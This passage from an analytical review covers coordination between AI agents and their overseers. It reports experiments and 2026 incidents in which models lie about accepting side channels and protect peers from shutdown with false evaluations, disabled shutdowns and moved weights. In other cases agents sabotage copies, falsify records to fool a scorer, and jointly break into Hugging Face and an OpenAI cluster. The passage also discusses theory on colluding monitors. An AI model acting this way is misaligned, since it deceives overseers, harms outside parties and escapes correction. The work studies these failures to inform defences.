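Sonnet 5 also refused every offer when the instructions said that the evaluator could *not* see its decision. If it had been worried about getting caught, it should have accepted more often in that case. It may have inferred from the mention of an evaluator that this was a test.

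The researchers then asked agents that had accepted a tool whether they had done so. Sonnet 5 always admitted to accepting the channel if the observer could check the record, and always denied it otherwise. With no penalty at stake, GPT-5.5 denied it in 47% of the cases where the observer couldn't check, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 13%. Opus 5 never did. In 65 of the 72 denials across both tools, the agent had also chosen to keep the tool. Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting fair tools, which suggests that it wasn't lying mainly to protect a partner.

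Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying an overseer's power. Some agents faced an observer who could check the record, and some stood to lose 10 points if anyone established that they had accepted. Checking made a large difference, while the penalty had no consistent effect. But the experiment measured whether one agent lied about itself. It would be more informative about balancing if the lie worked only when both partners told it.

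### Protecting another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter and colleagues (2026), comes closer to the problem of monitors that won't report. The researchers, at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, put one agent in charge of judging or managing another. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes scenarios from the study in which the agent works for a fictional AI company and either evaluates the other model's work or looks after the server that stores that model. If the agent does its job properly, the company shuts the other model down. Nobody asks the agent to prevent the shutdown.

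The agent learns from a company file or its own stored memory how well it and its peer have worked together. The file sums this up as a trust score out of 10: 9.5 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

All eight models protected their peers some of the time. Some gave falsely high evaluations or interfered with the shutdown. Others moved the peer's files to safety against instructions, or followed the rules only when they thought people were watching. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's files in up to 97%. These are the highest figures from many combinations of model, scenario and relationship, so they aren't typical rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, called them unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

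Agents protected trusted peers more strongly, but every model in Kahn's account also gave bad peers some protection. An agent that was only repaying past help would have had no reason to protect a bad peer. A peer's presence also affected how agents treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one.

This isn't quite a coalition as defined here, because the agents don't coordinate. The peer supplies only past work and a record of past cooperation, and takes no part in protecting itself. An overseer therefore has no bargain to break up by rewarding one agent for reporting the other. That is arguably worse for someone who relies on AI monitors, because a monitor that protects other agents without being asked doesn't need a private channel to do it.

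### Loyalty, role-play or reluctance to harm

Critics have questioned whether the scenarios were realistic, and some argue that the models may have recognized a simulation, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). Instructions have also produced this kind of result before. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models' efforts to save *themselves* in earlier tests nearly vanished once the instructions stopped stressing how important the goal was. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language. The team also ran the file-moving scenarios in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often moved the files.

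That is only a partial answer, because the story was invented even though the software was real. A file that rates a colleague's trustworthiness at 9.5 out of 10, shortly before the agent has to decide that colleague's fate, is also a fairly strong hint about what kind of story this is.

Another objection is that the models were imitating people. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he wasn't surprised, because the models learn from human writing and "humans are protective by default". Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought it more accurate to say that models do weird things that researchers should try to understand. Yujin Potter replied, "we are describing the outcome, not claiming an intrinsic motive." Potter and colleagues list role-play, patterns in the training data and an overextended idea of harm among the possible causes. Song thinks developers need to monitor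 the behaviour whatever its cause.

Song is right that a false evaluation does the same damage whatever its cause, but knowing the cause helps predict when it will happen again. An agent playing the role of a loyal colleague would probably stop giving false evaluations once the scenario no longer called for that role, while an agent that really wants its peer to survive would probably look for another way to protect it.

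A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested whether the loyalty was specific to AIs. It kept the history of cooperation but replaced the AI peer with a human employee, who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, agents protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference, which is evidence against a special loyalty between AIs. But losing a job isn't the same as being shut down. If models think firing a person is much worse than shutting down software, equal protection would suggest that they favour AIs somewhat.

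The replication supports the original finding that agents protect trusted peers more, but it did not reproduce all of the numbers. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when it reran its own tests of Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed something. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how that model behaves now.

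In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 broke the rules, its written reasoning included both the conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead, so misunderstanding explains little of its rule-breaking. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more often, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 do so less often.

A general reluctance to cause harm, perhaps mixed with role-play, seems to explain these results best. It would account for Haiku's open refusals, the protection of bad peers and the similar treatment of people. It isn't one of the four explanations for joint conduct set out earlier, and it has little to do with the overseer's strength. Profit explains the results poorly because the scenarios offer the agent no obvious reward for saving its peer.

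An experimenter could test for balancing by having two agents grade each other in a setup where they avoid a shutdown only if both give false grades. The experimenter would then vary the overseer's other powers, as in the comparison of two overseers suggested earlier. Agents that are merely reluctant to do harm should give false grades equally often whatever those powers are.

### Copies that sabotage each other

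Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of one model didn't get along, though they would be expected to get along particularly well if AIs were loyal to their own kind. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several models.

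The agents quickly decided that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs and disabled each other's accounts, and some disguised their own code as another agent's. Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some by passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce or never settled. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Even so, the more capable models often locked the others out before reaching a truce.

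This is strong evidence against automatic loyalty between copies, but weaker evidence against superrational cooperation, because the agents may not have known they were dealing with copies.

The truces most resemble agents siding with each other against their principals. In many of them, the agents apologized, removed their hostile code and asked for a person to step in, which is what an overseer would want. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. The instructions were incompatible, so at least two of the three users would have been disappointed anyway. But the agents settled the matter among themselves, and the contest wasn't entirely neutral, because the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem fair to the others and would probably favour Rust.

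The experiment had three agents, and sometimes one had locked the others out, so two weaker agents could also have united against a stronger one. Anthropic's four outcomes don't show whether any did. Recounting the logs could show this, and would test balancing better than most of the games do, because nobody told these agents to form alliances or even that they had opponents.

Correlated behaviour may explain how the fighting started. All three copies saw their work disappear, and all three made the same hostile guess about why. Anthropic found similar conformity in other experiments. In one, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their code branch exactly the same name. In another, agents flooded a shared queue for computing jobs without needing to agree on it, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

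Anderson takes the sabotage as a warning that collusion is not the only danger. Developers want agents to stick to their own task when a group tries to recruit them, but an agent that is too attached to its task may fight anyone who gets in the way. Training that reduces one problem could therefore make the other worse.

### Teams that leave out their objectors

Agents can also fail their overseer by cooperating exactly as instructed. Cooperating this way made Shen and colleagues' teams less aligned than single agents running the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, the team was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US regulators had acted against companies. One client, for example, wanted to increase a bank's profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory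 lending. In the other two tasks, a software team built a system to recommend news or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

The client usually benefits, since it gets a more profitable plan. The team harms the people the plan affects and, in a sense, the developer, because it breaks the developer's published rules for the model's conduct.

With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

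Shen and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to how teams divide work. An agent producing only a financial projection doesn't consider who might get hurt, whereas a single agent works on the whole problem. Reviewers didn't make up for this. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent did so without comment, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

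The treatment of objectors looks more like a coalition against members who took the overseer's side. When members of the consultancy raised ethical concerns, colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The better guess for now, though, is that the agents were writing to whoever helped them finish the job, since they had no evident reason to protect each other. One could test this by having some members hold up the work for a harmless reason, such as missing data. If the others dropped them just as quickly, the exclusion would have nothing to do with ethics or the overseer.

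The gap also depends on the model. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, but it scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 showed almost no gap in two of the three settings.

| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1's behavior by about the same amount alone and in a team, so the team still behaved worse than the single agent by about as much as before. A developer who had tested only the consultancy and the sepsis system could easily have concluded that the new model had fixed the problem.

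## Incidents in which agents coordinated during real tests

In July 2026, agents in two tests of hacking skill attacked real people and organisations, some of them working together. Neither test was designed to study coordination, so critics can't object, as they did to the shutdown experiments, that researchers had written a story about loyalty for the agents to act out. But nobody reran the events with one factor changed, so the causes are harder to identify.

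### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Each agent was meant to work alone. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company used weaker safeguards than customers get because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Its monitors, which read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, did not run on these tests. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

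Most of the independent evidence comes from Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI could redact their report. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading, and they found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Their account of the agents' reasons is therefore less reliable than their account of which agent wrote what.

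ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these posted a request for ideas inside a shared service that agents used to install software. Over 50 agents were posting there within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually did. The agents soon worked out how to generate the hidden code for any task.

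The agents could have submitted the codes and stopped, because OpenAI's version of the automatic scorer did not check how they had obtained each one. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate, and came to think that Hugging Face might hold useful information about the scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack, which did not improve their scores. They included over 90% of the 533 agents who were active on the message board at the time.

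The agents formed a coalition and divided the work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. This successor sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents could veto a plan or ask others to pause, though some ignored these requests and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

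### Why the agents joined

The investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
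| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, but it appears that nearly all the agents were trying to get something that would help them pass. None of the categories concerns weakening OpenAI.

Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated until a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics. One agent that had helped break into Hugging Face vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering.

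None of the agents told a human, and the investigators found only three to six transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent considered it. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Their silence resembles the agreed silence that cartel theory describes, except that they had been offered no reward for speaking up. We can't infer from their silence whether they would have covered for each other if OpenAI had asked.

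Self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. The investigators noticed no free-riding, although each agent could have left the research to others and used the results. An agent loses little by sharing a discovery, which may partly explain this. Some contributions required more sacrifice. One agent proposed leaving behind scripts that would send the group information about the scorer after an agent had submitted its answer. When its own turn came, it decided that a more ambitious version was too likely to ruin its submission, and deleted the script. But at least one of the agents that agreed to end their runs for the group still had a very large budget left.

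By contrast, three copies of Claude sabotaged each other in an Anthropic experiment where they had to rewrite the same program in different languages. One agent's progress destroyed another's work, whereas an ExploitGym agent lost nothing when another passed. The comparison isn't clean because the models came from different companies, but it suggests that what agents stand to gain or lose matters more than whether they are copies.

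### Whether OpenAI was the target

Up to 13 July, the agents mainly targeted the scorer. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, mostly small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. The agents tried to get round security checks at both companies when these blocked their next step. If they had been balancing against their overseer, they should have tried to reduce OpenAI's power over them, but they hardly considered the people at OpenAI in their reasoning.

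The tasks that agents discussed are also evidence against balancing. OpenAI had the same power over every agent in the test, so agents with easy tasks had as much reason to oppose it as agents with impossible ones. But according to OpenAI's technical report, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, which made up 22% of the total. This is probably partly because stuck agents searched more widely and so were more likely to find the board. The comparison would be more informative if agents with easy tasks had found it just as often.

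The events of 13 to 19 July fit balancing better. Agents turned back to OpenAI's systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of computers that supported the test environments. Taking over an overseer's machines is about the most direct way software can reduce the overseer's power. The motive may still have been the same as before, since OpenAI's technical report describes the models' actions in the incident as a by-product of trying to solve the test tasks.

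*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* didn't cover that week. In the online discussion of it, one reader complained that the agents had become cluster administrators and nobody outside OpenAI had looked into it. The complaint seems fair, since this was the part of the incident where the agents most clearly attacked their overseer. An agent that takes control of its overseer's computers to get a better score could also use them to avoid being shut down, even if that wasn't its original goal.

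### Mythos 5 and the UK institute

The second incident began on 25 July, during another hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to the institute's statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

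There is less evidence of coordination here than at OpenAI. The Hugging Face investigators cite AISI's report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so some agents in separate runs appear to have been in contact. The count of 19 actions can't show how much that contact mattered, because ten copies of a model given the same challenge and the same internet access may well attack the same people without helping each other.

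Mythos 5 also submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Several accounts pressing for the same change would look like a coalition to the maintainer, even if one agent controlled them all. The maintainer rejected the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI seems to have been largely irrelevant to what the agents were trying to do. It had deliberately given them internet access, so they did not have to bypass any barrier to get online, and the people they attacked had no authority over them.

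### Many agents under human direction

Agents can also work together on an attack without having decided to. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The operators chose the targets and built a system that divided the work among many Claude agents. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions.

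The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. An agent could have done one of these tasks without knowing that it was part of an attack, let alone a coalition. Anthropic was an obstacle because it could cut off the operators' access, and they got around it by deceiving Claude. If anyone was trying to weaken a stronger rival, it was the operators.

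Someone defending a victim's network might have trouble telling this campaign from the Hugging Face attack. In both, many agents split up the work of an intrusion and built on each other's results. They differ in who assigned the work, which the victim usually can't see.

### Training, imitation and shared circumstances

OpenAI trains its models to launch subordinate agents, hand work to them and exchange information through an official tool. Its main explanation for the improvised message boards is that this habit spread to situations where the tool was missing. During one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

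The explanation also fits the agents' readiness to take orders from strangers. In the investigators' random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinator. But only a quarter of the agents in the table gave an assignment as a reason for joining the attack, and OpenAI hasn't reported a comparison with a similar model trained without subordinate agents.

Training may have encouraged the behaviour more directly. In May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking others to upload it, and other agents soon found such notes and began writing their own. OpenAI says that training then reinforced the use of improvised channels. The main model was trained while an unauthorised message board was available, so in July it may have been repeating behaviour that training had already rewarded, rather than generalising from the official tool. Training one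 copy of a model with the official tool but no way to improvise, and another with improvised channels but no official tool, would help to separate the two explanations.

Imitation probably explains part of how the attack spread. Agents copied each other's ways of organising messages, and one gave "peers doing it" as its reason for carrying on. But participation among agents on the board also rose rapidly from about 20% after one of them confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. That success was useful information, so even an agent that cared only about its own score would have become more interested.

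The agents' shared circumstances explain how they found each other. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on the same model, and they had the same software service and many of the same impossible tasks. Two message boards appeared about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. This correlated behaviour would probably have occurred even if the agents had been unable to read each other's messages, but the handovers, assignments and vetoes that followed depended on reading those messages.

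### How often, and what would have happened otherwise

The incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents coordinate. Unsanctioned action occurred in 8% of AISI's runs. At OpenAI, 1,200 agents would be 6% of a hypothetical total of 20,000, but most of them found a board that another agent had already started. For estimating a rate, the incident is therefore closer to one case than to 1,200.

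Both tests also asked agents to hack and removed protections that normally discourage it. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and supporting software it uses for ChatGPT, its measure of how inclined a model was to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The measure doesn't cover coordination, so agents doing ordinary office work might still pass each other notes even if they rarely attacked anyone.

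We also don't know how many incidents went unnoticed. In June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the software service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar conduct it might have missed. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To calculate an incident rate, companies would also need to record how many comparable runs had no incident.

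In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the summer's incidents had different causes but a common failure: "they weren't being monitored". Monitoring might have stopped the attacks early, but that wouldn't tell us whether the attacks needed coordination.

The agents might have caused trouble without coordinating. In May, an agent that was missing a file used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it, apparently on its own initiative. But the investigators think the group in July reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. Running the same model on the same tasks with no way to leave messages would help check this, but OpenAI has cut off access to that model. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but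 it accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack.

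## Supervising many agents: theory and countermeasures

Better monitoring, the obvious response to the July incidents, helps only if the monitor reports what it finds. An AI monitor might instead side with the agents it watches. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the same problem in companies, where a foreman or an auditor can also gain by keeping someone's secret.

### A supervisor with something to sell

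The standard model comes from Tirole (1985), *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. An agent works for a principal, who may be the owner, the buyer or, in the summary by Wu (2010), *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies*, anyone the agent's work affects. The principal can't watch the agent closely, so it hires a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job was easier than the agent let on. The principal could use this proof to pay the agent less, so the agent wants the supervisor to report finding nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but can't invent it.

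Suppose hiding the proof is worth 10 to the agent, and half of any side payment is lost, perhaps because the agent and supervisor have to disguise it. The agent will pay up to 10, so the supervisor can receive at most 5. The principal can prevent the deal by offering the supervisor at least 5 for the proof. Tirole showed that the principal does at least as well by making side deals unprofitable as by allowing them, but supervision still costs more than it would with an honest supervisor.

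The principal may have cheaper options. If the proof did less damage, so that hiding it was worth only 6 to the agent, a reward of 3 would be enough. The principal could also hire two supervisors who both see the proof, and pay only the first to report it. Either supervisor could earn the whole reward, r, by breaking a deal with the agent to hide the proof, so the agent would have to spend 2r on each of them, or 4r in total. It can't afford that once r is above 2.5.

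An agent can also pay a supervisor not to look in the first place. Suppose looking costs the supervisor 0.1 and turns up proof half the time. A supervisor who agrees not to look saves that cost, so the reward has to rise from 5 to 5 + 0.1/0.5 = 5.2. If looking turns up proof only one time in 50, the reward has to be 10. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) found that the principal can ignore this kind of deal if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Those conditions may not hold when supervisors look for serious misconduct by AI agents, because such misconduct is probably rare.

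Side deals are harder to make when the two sides know little about each other. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, analysed colluders who can talk but have private information. To see why this helps the principal, suppose hiding proof is worth 4 to half of all agents and 10 to the rest. The supervisor can't tell which kind it is dealing with, and it receives only half of what an agent pays. If it demands 4, every agent pays and it receives 2. If it demands 10, only half of them pay, but it receives 5 from each of those. With a reward of 1 for reporting proof, demanding 10 earns it an average of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, so it demands 10, and the principal gets the proof from the half of agents who won't pay. If the supervisor knew each agent's stake, it could get at least 2 from every agent, so a reward of 1 would not persuade it to report any proof.

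When several agents have related information, a principal can easily check their reports by comparing them. Collusion can also undermine this check, since the agents can agree on a story first. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) showed that the principal has to give up some efficiency if such agents can collude.

These theoretical models assume that a supervisor wants something in return for staying silent, but an AI monitor built on the same model as the agent may stay silent without a bribe. In the shutdown experiments, AI models gave false evaluations to protect peers that had offered them nothing. A reward for reporting might outweigh that reluctance, but it can't help if the monitor never recognises the misconduct because it shares the agent's blind spot. Copies of one model may also be good at guessing each other's stakes, which would remove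 the uncertainty that makes side deals fail.

It is also hard to say how much of a "side payment" between AIs would be lost. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort) traces this loss to the size of the stake, the accuracy of supervision and the supervisor's risk aversion. Risk aversion has no obvious equivalent in an AI monitor.

### Penalties

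*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures people use against cartels into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance, and looks for AI versions of each. As a sanction, an overseer could lower an agent's score, take away its tools or memory, or exclude it from the system. A penalty deters collusion if its size times the chance of getting caught is at least as large as the gain from colluding.

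Idowu and colleagues' main example is a simulation by Chica and colleagues, in which pricing programs almost stopped colluding once they faced a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average. This penalty is easy to apply because it requires no proof of an agreement to collude. But it would punish an honest seller with high costs and miss sellers who all charge the same high price, since none of them is above the average.

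A developer can escape penalties for an agent's bad record by changing the model slightly and entering it again under a new name. Heavier penalties also make a monitor's silence more valuable to the agent. If the agent would lose 40 instead of 10 from a report, the principal in the first example would have to offer the supervisor 20 instead of 5.

### Written rules and enforced rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforcement works better than instructions. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language-model firms could each make up to 100 units per round across two products, and each firm could make one of the products more cheaply. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of past results and kept notes. In an earlier experiment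 with this kind of market, Lin and colleagues found that firms tended to focus on one product each.

The researchers compared three versions:

- The firms had no rules against collusion.
- Each firm's instructions forbade collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring.
- A separate program watched the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and could rise to 100%. A firm could regain its good standing by spreading its production across both products.

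Each version ran 90 times, using three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each run received a score from 0 to 4 based on how concentrated each product's market was and how far each firm specialised, compared with ordinary competition.

| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
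| Runs with a score of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Written rules made no reliable difference. For pairs of GPT-5 Mini, the average score even rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairings, but the firms mostly didn't behave well from the start. The program stepped in during 81 of the 90 runs, and its first intervention came around round 5 on average. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

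We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fines. In the enforced version, firms also received a notice every round that described their status and advised them to diversify. The written rules never changed and gave no feedback. Sending the notices without the fines would help separate the two effects.

A more serious problem is that the score measures harm to customers poorly. The table below is calculated from the demand and costs in Lin and colleagues' market. The profit figures from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues imply the same competitive benchmark of $2,889 a round for the two firms together.

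| What each firm makes per round | Price | Profit per firm | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive amounts: 47 of its cheaper product, 27 of the other | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 of its cheaper product, none of the other | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 of its cheaper product, 5 of the other | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 30 of each | $70.00 | $1,500 | 0 |

The firms in Lin and colleagues' study often settled near the 80/5 split. That split gets the worst possible score, even though customers pay less than they would under competition and the firms earn no more than they would under it. Two firms that each make 30 of both products get the best score, even though they charge as much as a monopolist would. The enforcement program might still have caught them, because it also checks for firms whose output stays nearly identical.

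The profit totals raise the same doubt. Without rules, the two firms together earned about as much as they would have earned by competing for 28 rounds. Lin and colleagues' runs lasted 50 rounds. If these runs did too, the firms without rules earned much less than they would have by competing, so they were not running a successful cartel.

Dividing the market completely would still be tempting, since it raises each firm's profit by $356 a round. The lowest fine would take $630 of the $1,800, so it should deter a firm that expects to pay it at least 57% of the time. For the highest fine, 20% is enough.

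The experiment is good evidence that enforcement can change agents' conduct when a written prohibition doesn't. It is little evidence of whether agents would coordinate against the enforcer, because the firms had no way to act against it.

### Leniency for the first to report

Many competition authorities waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way in 2016, when the European Commission fined other members of its cartel €2.93 billion.

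Suppose the same offer is made to two AI agents that each gain 3 from a secret arrangement. Without the offer, staying silent is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to each agent, because the overseer has a 20% chance of discovering the arrangement and would then penalise each of them by 10. Under a leniency rule, the first to confess loses its gain but avoids the penalty, while the other loses its gain and is penalised by 10. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to lose 5. An agent should therefore stay silent only if it thinks its partner has less than a one-in-six chance of confessing. As in the revolt game, each agent's choice depends on how much it trusts the other.

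Two agents that trust each other completely would still stay silent. The overseer could change this by offering a reward of more than 1 to the first agent to confess, but Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might then take turns colluding and confessing. Taking turns loses the agents money overall as long as the one that doesn't confess is fined 10. It could become profitable if the agent that takes the blame is a copy its developer was about to replace anyway.

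Rewards also encourage false reports. Suppose a false report earns a reward of 5 if it goes undetected, and checks detect 20% of false reports. Lying then loses on average only if the penalty for being caught is more than 20. Reports are easier to check when they include messages or transactions that anyone can inspect than when a monitor says only that something looks suspicious.

Banerjee proposed a version of leniency for pricing agents that doesn't require a confession. The platform guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others punish it by cutting theirs. Suppose two sellers each earn $600 a week in a cartel. One that undercuts the other makes almost $1,200 for a week, then nothing during the price war that follows. If the platform tops up its income to $600 a week for as long as the war lasts, the seller always earns more by undercutting than by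 staying in the cartel. In Banerjee's theory, sellers who foresee this compete from the start, so the platform never has to pay.

Protecting agents from punishment works only against a cartel that relies on punishment. Tran and Yu found that most language models charging high prices didn't punish a rival who undercut them, so this protection would have changed nothing. These models may also have no secret agreement to confess.

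Even an agent inclined to report needs a way to do it. Some of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack saw no way to tell a human. Giving agents a reporting tool takes little effort, and an experimenter could vary the reward for using it to test whether rewards affect agents' reporting at all.

### Audits

No overseer can read everything, so Idowu and colleagues suggest auditing some activity because it looks suspicious and some at random. They include random audits because agents may learn what looks suspicious.

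Suppose an agent gains 1 from misconduct and faces a penalty of 20, and an audit recognises the misconduct half the time. To deter it, the overseer has to audit at least one episode in ten. If audits recognise the misconduct only a tenth of the time, the overseer has to audit at least half of all episodes.

Misconduct is hard to recognise when no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known failures among the items that human reviewers check and counting how many they catch, so that the overseer can estimate how often audits succeed. They also suggest slowing the agents down or adding reviewers when the workload exceeds a set limit.

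Authorities that buy goods and services have had some success with automated screening. Idowu and colleagues describe programs that learned from past cartels to pick out suspicious bids and still worked in other countries. Similar programs for AI agents would have far fewer confirmed cases of collusion to learn from, and could raise false alarms when agents behave alike without colluding.

### Limits on communication

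A cartel is weaker when its members are slow to detect cheating, so a marketplace could publish only average prices, or publish prices late. The European Commission tried a related measure when it made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they weren't committed to.

Within a team, designers can replace free conversation between agents with forms that have fixed fields. This leaves less room for private arrangements and also prevents ordinary mistakes, so it may be worth doing even if the agents would never collude. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. In their example, an assistant asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but doesn't mention the departure airport. If the request is in plain text, the booking agent guesses and gets it wrong, but if it comes as a form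 with an empty field, the agent asks.

Restricting messages doesn't stop tacit collusion, though, and the firms in the Cournot experiment had no way to talk. Restrictions can also prevent agents from explaining an unexpected problem or reporting one another. A reporting channel to the overseer should therefore stay open even if the channels between agents close.

### Varied models

Mixing different algorithms lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' market, but the Cournot experiment found no such effect from mixing language models. Without rules, the average collusion score was 3.22 for mixed pairs and 2.98 for identical ones. Each firm had one product it could make more cheaply, so two different models could easily have arrived at the same division of the market.

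Variety may matter more for monitors. Anderson argues that a monitor should always run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from another model family, because something that leads one copy astray is likely to affect the others. But different models can still make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong guesses would match a third of the time.

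Mixed groups can also spread errors. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist.

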